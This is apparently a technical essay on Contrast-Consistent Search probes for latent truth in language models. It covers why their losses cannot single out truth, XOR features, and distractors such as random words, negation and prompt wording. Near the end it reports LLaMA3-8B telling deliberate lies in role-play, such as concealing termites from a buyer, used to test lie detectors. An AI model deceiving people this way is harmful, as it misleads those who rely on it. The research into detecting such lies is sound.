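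p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

This probe has zero loss on every pair, which is the lowest possible loss, and its averaged prediction p̃(q) equals h(q). The proof consists of putting the two probabilities into the formulas:

L_cons = [h(q) + (1 − h(q)) − 1]² = 0

L_conf = min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0

p̃(q) = ½[h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))] = h(q)

The second line holds because h(q) is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers is always 0. The symmetric informativeness loss is zero for the same reason.

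Take the feature "starts with W", and let h(q) be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest.

| Question | Right answer | Starts with W | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Total loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was Mozart a composer? | yes | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Was Napoleon born in Peru? | no | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Are cats mammals? | yes | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Is 22+59=237? | no | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |

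The probe gets two of the four questions right, and flipping its answers still gives two right. A probe that answered all four correctly would also have a loss of zero.

In an interview with Vikrant Varma, who co-wrote the theorems, Filan (2024) gave the example of a probe that responds to "Are cats mammals?" with the answer to a question about who is prime minister of Australia. The loss is the same as for answering the original question, as long as the probe assigns a probability near 1 to either "Yes" or "No" and a probability near 0 to the other.

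The converse of the theorem also holds. The total loss is zero only at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so every zero-loss probe comes from a yes-or-no feature h, where h equals p(x⁺). A set of n questions therefore has exactly 2ⁿ zero-loss probes, one for each way of answering all the questions. Four questions have 16, and 600 questions have about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. Only two of these probes separate right answers from wrong ones on every question, the one with every answer right and its exact reverse.

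As Farquhar and colleagues point out, a real CCS probe can only come close to these solutions, because its sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1. This does not favor truth over other features, since outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 give the same small loss for every choice of h.

A probe that reads only the topic of a question fails the consistency test because the topic is the same in both texts, but the probe in Theorem 1 also uses the answer word. It outputs 1 for a text that starts with W and ends in "Yes", and for a text that starts with another letter and ends in "No". Any yes-or-no feature of the question, combined with the answer word in this way, takes opposite values on the two texts in a pair. Logic alone therefore cannot support Burns and colleagues' claim that few other features share truth's consistency. The claim has to be about which of these combinations a language model represents.

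### Reversing answers without changing the loss

Trained probes are imperfect, and one might hope that truth stands out among them even if it doesn't among perfect ones. Theorem 2 rules this out for the symmetric loss. Take any probe p, with induced classifier f, and any other classifier g that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. Wherever f and g agree, leave the two probabilities alone. Wherever they disagree, replace both by their complements:

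p′(x⁺) = 1 − p(x⁺) and p′(x⁻) = 1 − p(x⁻).

The new probe p′ has the same loss as p, and its induced classifier is g.

Farquhar and colleagues write both cases as one formula, using the operation a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a. This equals a when b is 0 and 1 − a when b is 1, so p′ = p ⊕ (f ⊕ g).

It is enough to check one pair whose probabilities are replaced by their complements. The sum of the two probabilities changes from p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) to 2 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻), so its difference from one changes sign but not size, and the consistency loss, which squares that difference, stays the same. The symmetric informativeness loss uses the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). Taking complements only reorders these four numbers, so this loss also stays the same. The averaged prediction changes from p̃(q) to 1 − p̃(q), which is on the other side of 0.5, so the answer reverses.

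The published proof leaves out a small exception to the last step. If p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) are equal, the averaged prediction is exactly 0.5 both before and after the change. Only values above 0.5 count as "yes", so the answer stays "no". The theorem therefore holds only if the two probabilities differ on every question whose answer must change. Exact ties should be rare after training, although a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything produces a tie on every question.

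The correction to the informativeness loss is essential here, because complements can change the original version. As shown earlier, (0.9, 0.2) costs 0.05 under the original loss and (0.1, 0.8) costs 0.02. But there is a simpler change that works for both versions. Instead of taking complements, exchange the two outputs:

p′(x⁺) = p(x⁻) and p′(x⁻) = p(x⁺).

Swapping a question's two outputs changes neither loss, because the losses depend only on the outputs' sum and minimum. The averaged prediction again becomes 1 − p̃(q). For example, the pair (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.2, 0.9), and the total loss is still 0.05. Swapping the outputs for every question gives the sign ambiguity that truth-disambiguation is meant to resolve. Swapping them for an arbitrary subset of questions can give any classifier, and choosing the better of two labellings cannot correct that.

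If a probe answers 540 of 600 questions correctly, swapping its two outputs on each of the 60 questions it gets wrong produces a perfect probe. Swapping them instead on 240 of the questions it gets right produces a probe that is right half the time. All three probes have the same loss, so the loss alone doesn't indicate how accurate a probe is.

All machine learning from examples has a related problem, because many rules fit the same training data but differ on new cases. A loss based on labels at least determines the answers to the training questions, since reversing a correct answer raises the loss. The CCS losses don't determine even those answers. Farquhar and colleagues compare their result with work by Locatello and others on learning, without labels, to represent independent factors of the data separately. Those factors also seem impossible to identify without supervision.

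The theorems are limited because their probes can treat every question separately. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the CCS probe may be unable to express an arbitrary solution, and that training may not find it even if the probe can express it. The solution training finds depends on inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a learning method to one solution among many that fit. The prompt, the optimiser and the language model all affect these tendencies, and Farquhar and colleagues see no robust argument that any of them favours knowledge. Varma told Filan that "all of the burden" then falls on which features are simple to extract from a given model.

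### What a linear probe can fit

The earlier count of zero-loss directions suggested that a linear probe can fit nearly every labelling when activations have many more dimensions than there are training questions, and an explicit construction proves it. Let uᵢ and wᵢ be the normalised activations of xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ for n questions. Normalisation makes the uᵢ sum to zero, and the wᵢ as well. Assume there are no other linear dependencies among these vectors, which requires at least 2n − 2 dimensions, far fewer than the earlier example has.

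Now choose any k of the questions to receive the answer "yes", and let the other n − k receive "no". Set b = 0 and look for a vector θ that satisfies

θ·uᵢ = 1/k and θ·wᵢ = −1/k for the "yes" questions,

θ·uᵢ = −1/(n − k) and θ·wᵢ = 1/(n − k) for the "no" questions.

Linear equations of this kind have a solution if the numbers on the right satisfy every linear dependency that the vectors on the left satisfy. Here there are only two dependencies: the x⁺ vectors sum to zero, and so do the x⁻ vectors. The required scores for the x⁺ texts sum to k/k − (n − k)/(n − k) = 0, and those for the x⁻ texts also sum to zero, so a suitable θ exists.

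The two scores in each pair are equal and opposite, so the consistency loss is exactly zero. Making θ longer leaves the answers unchanged and brings the informativeness loss as close to zero as we like. For example, suppose we want the probe to answer "yes" to 150 of the 600 questions and "no" to the other 450. If we give the "yes" pairs scores of 15 and −15 and the "no" pairs scores of −5 and 5, the average total loss is about 0.00003.

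The construction fails only when every question gets the same answer, because k or n − k is then zero. No linear probe can label every question yes, or every question no, from normalised activations, however many dimensions they have. The probe's answer to a question depends on the sign of θ·(uᵢ − wᵢ), and these values sum to zero over the training set, so they can't all be positive or all negative.

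With a single prompt and a few hundred questions, Theorem 1 therefore holds for linear probes on the training set in almost every case. This is no longer guaranteed when there are more activations than dimensions, which can happen when training combines all the prompts for a dataset. A linear probe may then be unable to fit some labellings. The derivation doesn't show which ones, and it gives no reason to think that the true labelling would be the one the probe could still fit.

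Fitting the training questions is also much easier than classifying new ones. A probe can fit coin tosses for 600 questions, but no rule connects those tosses to a new question's activation, so it will match new tosses about half the time. The CCS probes of Burns and colleagues were well above chance on questions left out of training, so they cannot have learned random labellings. The plausible alternatives to truth are features that generalize to new questions, and a probe can find one only if the activations have a direction that represents it in a contrast-consistent form.

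### The answer word multiplied by another feature

We can see what this form is by writing the features differently. Let y be 1 for a text that contains the first answer word, such as "positive", and −1 for one that contains the second, such as "negative". For the distractor, we can use an example from Farquhar and colleagues, who added random words to the end of film-review prompts and found that some of their probes learned these words instead of sentiment. Let h be 1 if the prompt ends in "Banana" and −1 if it ends in "Shed". Both members of a pair end in the same word.

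| End of the text | y | h | y·h |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| positive. Shed | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the activations have a separate coordinate for each of the last three columns, and each random word appears in half of the reviews. Normalisation removes y, which is the trace of the answer word. But h and y·h each have a mean of zero among the x⁺ texts and among the x⁻ texts, so normalisation leaves them unchanged.

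A probe that depends only on h violates consistency. If its score is 2h, both members of a "Banana" pair get a probability of about 0.88, and the consistency loss is 0.58. Because the two probabilities are equal, the probe gives no answer. If the score is 2y·h, the "Banana" pairs get 0.88 and 0.12 and the "Shed" pairs get 0.12 and 0.88. The consistency loss is then zero and the informativeness loss is about 0.014. This probe classifies every review followed by "Banana" as positive and every one followed by "Shed" as negative. It is the probe from Theorem 1, with h as the arbitrary feature.

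Computer scientists call this combination an exclusive-or, or XOR. It is "yes" when exactly one of the two features is "yes". If "yes" is coded as 1 and "no" as −1, the product of the two features is their exclusive-or with the sign flipped.

Truth has the same structure. Let a be 1 if the right answer to the question is the first answer word and −1 if it is the second. A text is true when the word it contains matches the right answer, so its truth value is y·a. "Are cats mammals? No" has y = −1 and a = 1, so y·a = −1 and the text is false. "Is 22+59=237? No" has y = −1 and a = −1, so y·a = 1 and the text is true. Varma made this comparison to Filan, saying that even without a distractor, the model has to compute an exclusive-or of the statement's truth and the answer word.

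Every contrast-consistent yes-or-no feature is the product of y and some feature of the question. A feature that is v on x⁺ and −v on x⁻ equals y·v, where v depends only on the question. Truth is one such feature, and the "Banana" probe is another.

This limits what better normalisation can achieve. A procedure that removed every interaction between the answer word and the question would remove y·h, but it would also remove y·a, leaving nothing contrast-consistent. If the experimenter already knows the distractor, they can instead subtract separate means for the "Banana" and "Shed" texts, which removes y·h and keeps truth as long as the right answers are balanced within each group. This works because the experimenter specifies which feature to remove, and subtracting separate means by right answer would remove truth in the same way.

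### Whether models represent the product

So far, the example has assumed a coordinate for y·h. A linear probe can't construct one from y and h, because any linear score has the form c₀ + c₁y + c₂h. The scores for the two texts where y·h = 1 add up to 2c₀, since the other terms cancel, and the scores for the two texts where y·h = −1 add up to the same value. A probe that classified all four correctly would need the first sum to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible. The language model must therefore have computed y·h, or something close to it, before the probe reads the activations.

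Several readers of the theorems found this hard to believe. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) says he doubted whether some of the published results were possible. Rohin Shah, another of Varma's co-authors, replied that the probe had learned the exclusive-or of the random word and the answer word, and that the model's activations represented this combination along its own direction. Marks thought the general idea behind this reply was "absolutely bonkers" and set out to refute it.

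One of his reasons was capacity. If a model stored the exclusive-or of any two features it represents, it would also have to store combinations of those combinations. Three features would give four more, for a total of seven, and n features would give a total of 2ⁿ − 1. Thirteen features would give 8,191, which is more than the 5,120 entries in the activations of LLaMA-2-13B, the model Marks tested.

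The other reason was that probes often work on data unlike their training data, which they should not do if every exclusive-or were as prominent as the features it combines. Let t be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let s be 1 if the speaker is Alice and −1 if it is Bob, so that t·s represents their exclusive-or. A probe trained only on Alice's statements can't distinguish t from t·s, because s is always 1. If t and t·s vary equally, the probe will weight them equally, and its score will be t + t·s. That score is always zero for Bob's statements, so the probe's accuracy on them should fall to chance.

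Shah suggested two reasons why a model might represent this exclusive-or, though he did not claim that models represent every exclusive-or. First, a model that stores two features and their product along three separate directions can compute any of the 16 yes-or-no functions of those features in one linear step. With only the two original directions, it cannot compute the exclusive-or or its opposite in one linear step. Second, when a text ends in a verdict on an earlier statement, the model needs this kind of combination to judge whether the verdict is right.

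The objection to CCS also assumes much less than the capacity argument does. It requires only the products of the answer word with individual question features, and n features have only n such products. Combining several question features with the answer word would give the probe more alternatives to truth, but the objection doesn't need them, because one prominent alternative is enough to make the probe find something other than truth.

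Varma described the effect to Filan as entanglement rather than a deliberate exclusive-or. The model does some computation that depends on both "Banana" and the claim that the review is negative. A commenter on the post by Marks suggested that the model may represent one feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present. Suppose the activation is y·(1, 0.1) when the text ends in "Banana" and y·(1, −0.1) when it ends in "Shed". If h is 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", the activation is (y, 0.1·y·h) in both cases. Normalisation removes the first coordinate and leaves (0, 0.1·y·h), which is the small difference in how the model represents the answer word. A linear probe can recover it perfectly.

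To test the claim, Marks used statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand" and their negations, about 1,500 of each. He put "Alice:" before half of the statements and their negations and "Bob:" before the rest. Each text then had three features: whether it starts with "Alice", whether it contains "not", and whether it is true. He chose the exclusive-or of the first two as a test case because he could see no reason for a model to compute it. He trained linear probes with labels on 80% of the data, using the layer 14 activations at the final full stop, and tested them on the rest.

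In every case Marks tried, a linear probe could classify the exclusive-or with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. In one variation, very close to the disputed experiment, the inputs were random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", and a linear probe could again classify the exclusive-or of the last two words. Marks concluded that Shah had been right. This conclusion depends on accuracy on the test questions, because a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of only 2,400 training statements in 5,120 dimensions.

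Marks also imitated the normalisation step by subtracting one mean from the statements with "not" and another from those without it. A linear probe could then no longer detect "not", but it could still detect the exclusive-or of "not" with the speaker, and of "not" with truth. The explanation of the "Banana" probe requires this behaviour.

He used "linearly represents" to mean only that some linear probe can classify the feature accurately, whether or not the model uses it. This is enough for the objection to CCS, because the probe can still find a product instead of truth even if the model never uses that product.

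### Where the products come from and how strongly they vary

If any complicated network mixed its inputs in this way, an untrained one should do so too. When Filan asked about this, Varma thought it plausible that a randomly initialised network would also yield a probe for the random words, though his team had not checked. Marks found evidence against this by shuffling the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, which erased what it had learned but kept many of the weights' statistical properties. A linear probe could still detect "Alice" and "not", but its accuracy on their exclusive-or was no better than 75%. A probe can reach 75% even if the network has no separate direction for the exclusive-or, by detecting "at least one of the two", which differs from the exclusive-or in only one of the four cases.

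The shuffled model's result may depend on how many copies of a feature the activations contain. In the discussion of the post, Fabien Roger reported passing artificial features through small random networks. A linear probe could read their exclusive-or when the input contained many copies of each feature, but not when it contained only one. Language models often store features redundantly, so some exclusive-ors may arise as a side effect of other computation, although Roger was unsure whether the models store enough copies for this to happen.

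Another commenter tried to repeat the finding with a different model, combining the name "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. In what the commenter called a preliminary result, probes reached over 90% accuracy on each feature separately but at most 75% on the exclusive-or, depending on the layer. The simpler rule also achieves 75%, so this result is not evidence that the model represented the product. There is good evidence that linear probes can recover such products in the cases that Marks tested, but this does not seem to hold for every model and pair of features.

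If the products vary less than the basic features, that would explain why probes carry over to new data at all. Suppose truth varies three times as strongly as its product with the speaker, so that the two coordinates are 3t and t·s. A probe trained on Alice's statements, with a limit on the length of θ, will weight the coordinates in the ratio 3 to 1 and have a score of 9t + t·s. This is 10t for Alice and 8t for Bob, so the probe still classifies all of Bob's statements correctly. Marks found that a truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" ones. Transfer from ordinary statements to negated ones was less successful.

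His principal components support the same explanation. The presence of "not" showed up along the first component and "Alice" along the third, while their exclusive-or appeared only from about the sixth. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reaches a similar result for a toy network that computes the logical "and" of its inputs. A linear readout can recover both a basic feature and an exclusive-or, but the exclusive-or needs larger weights. Its readout vector is about 2.4 times as long, based on the weights given for the network's groups of neurons. Methods that penalise large weights will therefore tend to choose the basic feature.

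This preference for basic features protects a probe trained with labels from distractors, but it does little to protect CCS. Normalisation removes y and the consistency loss penalises h, which leaves only products for the probe to find. The result then depends on whether y·h varies more than y·a. Shah expects that without normalisation nearly all of the experiments would have produced probes for the answer word itself. He also distinguishes useful products from incidental ones. Truth is formally an exclusive-or in this setting, but the model may give it as much weight as a basic feature because it helps with prediction.

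It is reasonable to think that y·a will often be the strongest product. Filan argued that a sentence mostly conveys its meaning, and that it is useful for a model to track whether a statement is true, because a speaker who has just said something false is more likely to do so again. Varma accepted this for simple statements, but expected the answer to be much less clear when a text also evokes what some group of people believes. He also thought that a model would at some point run out of capacity for computing joint functions, and that the prominence of each would depend on the context and on how many other features were present. Neither offered a way to predict which product will be strongest in a given dataset.

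A probe that reads a product can be highly accurate even if the model has no representation of truth. Marks suggests that this may explain why CCS worked on the rather small models and awkward prompts that Burns and colleagues used. Let w be 1 if a film review contains the word "great" and −1 if it doesn't. Reviews containing "great" are more likely to be positive, so the product y·w helps predict whether the text ends in the right answer. If the word matched the sentiment in 80% of reviews, a probe that read y·w would satisfy both losses and be 80% accurate on new reviews. Distinguishing it from a probe that reads y·a would require reviews in which the word doesn't match the sentiment.

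## Random words, sentiment, negation and prompt wording as distractors

A probe that tracks the word "great" is hard to tell apart from one that tracks sentiment, because the two probes usually give the same answers. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem by planting a feature unrelated to sentiment, so a probe's answers show whether it has found the planted feature or sentiment.

### Random words

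Farquhar and colleagues began with film reviews from IMDb and the model Chinchilla. The default prompt contains a review and ends by calling its sentiment "positive" in x⁺ and "negative" in x⁻. For the modified prompts, they split the reviews at random into two equal halves and added a full stop and a word after the label, "Banana" in one half and "Shed" in the other. Both members of a pair therefore ended in the same word. They trained CCS from 50 random seeds and scored every probe against both the review's sentiment and the added word.

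All the label-free methods classified sentiment accurately with the default prompts, but their accuracy fell to chance (50%) with the modified prompts. PCA and k-means separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews instead. The CCS runs split into two clusters, and in a substantial number of runs the probe identified the added word with 100% accuracy. The remaining runs apparently did not classify by sentiment either, since their accuracy on it was at chance.

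The added word was probably a strong distractor because of its position. CCS reads the last token, which now belongs to "Banana" or "Shed" instead of the answer word. The probes that identified the added word must have read the exclusive-or of that word and the answer word. A plot of the top three principal components still showed examples grouped by sentiment, but less prominently than by added word.

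The results varied by dataset. On BoolQ, Chinchilla's results resembled those on the film reviews, except that accuracy with the default prompts was not high. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose which of two topics fits a text, the top principal component corresponded to the right answer and the second to the added word, so PCA and k-means predicted the right answer well. CCS found the right answer with some seeds and the added word with others.

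The DBpedia result supports the claim that relative salience determines which feature these methods find. It also suggests that keeping only the run with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues do, would probably have helped on DBpedia but, on the film reviews, selected a probe that detects the random word.

The language model's training also matters. T5-11B behaved much like Chinchilla on the film reviews and BoolQ, with lower accuracies. T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of the same model trained further to follow instructions, was more resistant. The label-free methods often still recovered the right answer from it, although with some seeds CCS found the random word instead. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the extra training made the difference. Most chatbots now get similar training, so the Chinchilla result may overstate how easily a stray word would mislead a probe today. But T5-FLAN-XXL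 is a single model from 2022, and CCS was not reliable even on that model.

Farquhar and colleagues concede that no real dataset has "Banana" at the end of half its prompts. Their experiment shows that the two losses don't prevent a probe from learning an irrelevant feature, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary data contain one.

### Good and bad events

The cause-and-effect questions in COPA provide an example of a distractor that nobody added deliberately. One question gives the event "The bar closed" and two possible causes, "It was crowded" and "It was 3 AM". The two members of the contrast pair are identical except that one ends in "choice 1" and the other in "choice 2".

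Since CCS did poorly on these questions with Llama-2-7b, Schouten and Bloem used their eigenproblem to see how else the pairs differed. Two eigenvalues stood out from the rest, so they read the questions whose activations lay furthest out along the top direction. The table shows some of these questions, with the position of each member of the pair along that direction.

| Event | Member that picks the bad event | Position | Member that picks the better event | Position |
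|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host served dinner to his guests. | His guests went hungry. | 3.23 | His guests were gracious. | −2.25 |
| The scientist conducted an experiment. | She fabricated her data. | 3.91 | She validated her theory. | −2.94 |
| The woman filed a restraining order against the man. | The man stalked her. | 3.32 | The man called her. | −2.48 |
| The smoke alarm went off. | I burnt my dinner. | 3.06 | I lit a candle. | −2.18 |

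The direction separates bad events from good ones. The bad event is the less plausible answer in the first two rows and the more plausible one in the last two, so knowing which event is worse doesn't help answer the questions. When neither answer was clearly good or bad, both answers had positions close to zero. For "I pushed the gas pedal", with the answers "The car accelerated" and "The car door opened", both positions were below 0.4.

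The top direction predicted the right answer with 53% accuracy, while the second reached 70%, slightly better than the best CCS run, at 68%. PCA on the differences gave the same ordering, with 54% for the first component and 71% for the second. A similar gap appeared on RTE, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. There the first component was 49% accurate, the second 68%, and the median CCS run 50%.

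Schouten and Bloem inferred the meaning of the top direction from extreme examples and did not measure its agreement with independent ratings of the events. "Good or bad" is therefore an interpretation, though the examples make it convincing. They also needed the right answers to find out that the second direction matched truth better. An experimenter without labels could see from the eigenvalues that the pairs differ in two main ways, but would still have to guess which one is truth.

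### Statements and their negations

A contrast pair can use "Yes" and "No", or it can add "not" to a statement, as in "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". In the second case, normalisation has to remove the trace of "not".

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, made such pairs from short statements about science and about companies. They trained CCS probes on three late layers of LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model. The probes consistently reached a low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%, depending on the run. The table gives results for a non-linear probe with one hidden layer of 100 units.

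| Layer | Total loss | Accuracy | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

These losses are tiny compared with the 0.20 of a probe that always outputs 0.4. About half of the affirmative statements and about half of the negated ones were true, so a truth probe would average about 0.5 in both columns. In the first two rows, the probe had instead learned to detect "not", and it gave nearly every affirmative statement a probability close to 1, whether or not it was true. In the last row, it had learned something else that was equally useless for recognising truth.

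Normalisation did not prevent this, even though Levinstein and Herrmann divided by the standard deviation as well as subtracting the mean. These two steps give the affirmative and negated activations the same mean and spread in each entry, but the two sets can still differ in other ways, such as in how their entries vary together. A non-linear probe can use these differences.

Linear CCS probes have less freedom but did no better. In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a shorter online version of the paper, they had a loss of 0.002 to 0.004 and an accuracy of 53% to 56%. This may be because there were only 550 negated company statements, while the activations of a model this size have thousands of entries. As shown earlier, a linear probe can then reach a low loss with almost any pattern of answers, so a low loss on these pairs is not evidence that the probe has found any particular feature.

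Levinstein and Herrmann also tested probes trained with labels, on data collected by Azaria and Mitchell. Each probe was a small neural network that learned to classify affirmative statements on several topics. The table gives the probes' accuracy on science statements they had not seen. The last column is for probes also trained on the affirmative versions of those statements and on negated statements about companies.

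| Layer | Affirmative | Negated | Negated, after training with some negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

Accuracy in the middle column is below chance, so the probes got negated statements wrong more often than right. If a probe ignored "not", it would be right about a negated statement exactly when it was wrong about the original, so its accuracy would be about 18%. The observed 37% to 41% suggests that the probes responded to the negation, but not enough to classify most negated statements correctly.

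The probes had learned a feature that agreed with truth on affirmative statements but diverged from it on sentences containing "not". Labels alone therefore don't guarantee that a probe finds truth. Levinstein and Herrmann see this as the ordinary machine-learning problem of a classifier relying on an accidental correlation, such as recognising cows by the grass around them.

The choice of layers weakens the case against probing in general. In the discussion of *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, one reader argued that late layers deal mainly with individual tokens and that middle layers are a better place to look for abstract features. Another reported that the best probe for an 80-layer Llama model was at layer 22.

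### Truth and polarity in the same subspace

Probes on a middle layer did much better with negation. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) took activations from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, where true and false statements were furthest apart. They paired statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, with their negations, then trained CCS on five topics and tested it on the sixth. CCS had an average accuracy of 84.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over 20 training runs, so it can work with pairs built from negation. Logistic regression with labels reached 94.6%, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points.

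Bürger and colleagues also explain why a probe trained on affirmative statements fails on negated ones. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let s be the statement's polarity, 1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. They approximate its activation by

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τs·t_P.

Here μ is the mean activation for statements of the same topic and polarity. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, along which true statements always lie on the same side. The vector t_P is the polarity-sensitive direction, along which the sides are reversed for negated statements. The product τs is 1 when the statement would be true without any "not". For example, "The city of Bhopal is not in India" is false (τ = −1) and negated (s = −1), so τs = 1, because Bhopal is in India.

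For affirmative statements s = 1, and the activation moves along t_G + t_P as the statement goes from false to true. A probe trained only on these statements therefore tends to learn θ = t_G + t_P. For negated statements the activation moves along t_G − t_P instead, and the change in the probe's score is proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If the two vectors have the same length, this value is zero and the probe performs at chance. If t_P is longer, the value is negative and the probe gets most negated statements wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann's accuracies of about 40% fit this explanation, although they used a different model and non-linear probes.

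The same formula implies that CCS should favour t_G over t_P when each pair consists of a statement and its negation. Adding "not" reverses both τ and s, so τs stays the same. The component along t_P is therefore identical in both members of the pair, and the consistency loss penalises a probe that responds to it. The component along t_G changes sign, so a probe that responds to it can satisfy the loss. In this setting the consistency loss works as Burns and colleagues intended, steering the probe away from a feature that would mislead a classifier trained only on affirmative statements.

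That protection depends on how one builds the pairs. The table compares "The city of Bhopal is in India" with three other sentences.

| Change to the sentence | Truth | Whether the city is in the country named | Presence of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "not" | opposite | same | opposite |
| Name another country | opposite | opposite | same |
| Do both | same | opposite | opposite |

When x⁺ is always the affirmative member, normalisation removes the constant effect of "not". If the pairs differ only in the country, t_G and t_P are equally consistent, so CCS can learn any mixture of the two and may then fail on negated statements. If the pairs differ in both the country and the presence of "not", the two members are either both true or both false. The consistency loss then rules out truth but still allows the probe to find the underlying geographical fact.

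Schouten and Bloem replicated the shared structure in 2025 with a different method and a different model, Llama-2-7b. For each entry in the cities dataset, they took four sentences, which named either the right or the wrong country, with or without "not", and solved one eigenproblem for all six pairs. The first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated them by whether the city was in the country named, the feature that t_P carries. The third separated affirmative from negated statements. Bürger and colleagues report only two directions because they had already removed the third by subtracting a separate mean for each polarity. The agreement between the two studies is good evidence for the structure in simple factual sentences, though the replication covers only one dataset with a fixed template.

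The measurements by Bürger and colleagues also indicate how salient truth is. The two directions accounted for only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations, but more than 60% of the variance that remained after the researchers subtracted the means for topic and polarity and averaged over true and false statements. A label-free method can therefore find truth among the strongest features only if the contrast pairs cancel most of the other variation.

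Each topic also has its own distractors. When Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a probe trained with labels could still separate true from false statements about cities. But a probe trained on these reduced activations for both affirmative and negated city statements failed on other topics. It relied on features that correlate with truth only for cities. A CCS probe trained on one topic could just as easily rely on such features, so high accuracy within a single dataset is weak evidence of a general truth direction.

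A harder test used lies that the model produced itself. Bürger and colleagues gave LLaMA3-8B role-playing scenarios, such as an estate agent who needs to sell a house with hidden termites, and sorted its replies by hand into 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. On these, CCS trained on the simple statements averaged 73% accuracy with a standard deviation of 12 points, and logistic regression averaged 79% with a standard deviation of 8. Their method, which learns t_G from labels and adjusts the threshold for polarity, reached 93.8%. The two labelled methods differed by about 15 points, while CCS and logistic regression differed by 6, so in this test the direction a probe learned mattered more than whether it used labels.

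### The wording of the prompt

Prompt wording can alter a probe's accuracy even without an added distractor. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their default prompt gives a question and a proposed answer, which is right or wrong at random, and asks whether the answer is true or false. The "literal" prompt first adds an instruction to read each question literally, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless certain. The "professor" prompt presents the same instruction as one given to a Professor Smith. They took the wording unchanged from the original TruthfulQA paper, where it had improved models' answers, so they had not tuned it to produce an effect.

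With Chinchilla, the label-free methods did poorly under the default prompt. The methods did better under the literal and professor prompts, with the largest gains for PCA and k-means. Plots of the principal components showed no grouping by correct answer under the default prompt and modest grouping under the other two. The literal prompt doesn't mention a professor, so the improvement does not depend on a fictional character. T5-11B stayed mostly at chance under all three prompts. With T5-FLAN-XXL, the differences between prompts were less systematic than with Chinchilla, although k-means did clearly better with the professor prompt.

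This result is a problem for the claim that CCS rests on a principled objective. Each prompt produces its own activations and therefore its own probe, and all of these probes may have a low loss. If one were 60% accurate and another 75%, they would disagree on at least 15% of the questions, and their losses would not show which to trust. Farquhar and colleagues could rank the prompts because they had the right answers. An experimenter could not do this for questions that nobody can answer, where a label-free method would be most useful.

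Farquhar and colleagues describe the instruction to read questions literally as a detail that should not matter to a method that detects truth, but a defender of the method could reply that it is relevant. Many TruthfulQA questions have one answer in folklore and another in fact, and the instruction makes clear which one counts as true. The prompt also changes the language model's activations, and a probe can only detect what they encode. On this view, the sensitivity comes from the model, and a probe trained with labels would show it too.

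The reply is a good one, because lower accuracy under one prompt doesn't show that the probe found something other than truth. But the experimenter still has to choose a prompt, and can't use the losses to do it. One could choose the prompt that works best on questions with known answers and use it for the rest, but that reintroduces labels and assumes the best prompt for easy questions is also best for hard ones.

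Burns and colleagues train on many prompts at once, which avoids having to choose one. Farquhar and colleagues compared one template with several on the film reviews, BoolQ and DBpedia and found no major effect. A single template was slightly worse on BoolQ for two of the three models and slightly better in a few other cases. But those templates were different ways of posing the same task, so the comparison doesn't show whether a mixture would help when one prompt contains an instruction that the others lack.

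A prompt is one kind of context, and *Truth-value judgment in language models* examines context more systematically by measuring how a probe's output for a statement changes with the sentence before it. In one example about a picture, the premise "Four children are playing in some water" comes before the statement "The children are wet". The researchers also marked the premise as incorrect, replaced it with an unrelated one or with random characters, or left it out. They used Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters to test CCS, a variant of it and two methods trained with labels.

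A probe's output should change when a relevant premise is added, but not when random characters are. The error score is the change caused by the irrelevant text divided by the change caused by the relevant premise, so a score of 1 would mean that both change the output equally. Suppose a probe gives a statement a probability of 0.5 without a premise, 0.8 with the relevant one and 0.6 after random characters. The error is then 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33.

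The probes generally responded to relevant premises, but text that should have made no difference also often changed their outputs. The kind of error depended on the layer, model and data. Since two of the methods used labels, the CCS losses can't be the only cause.

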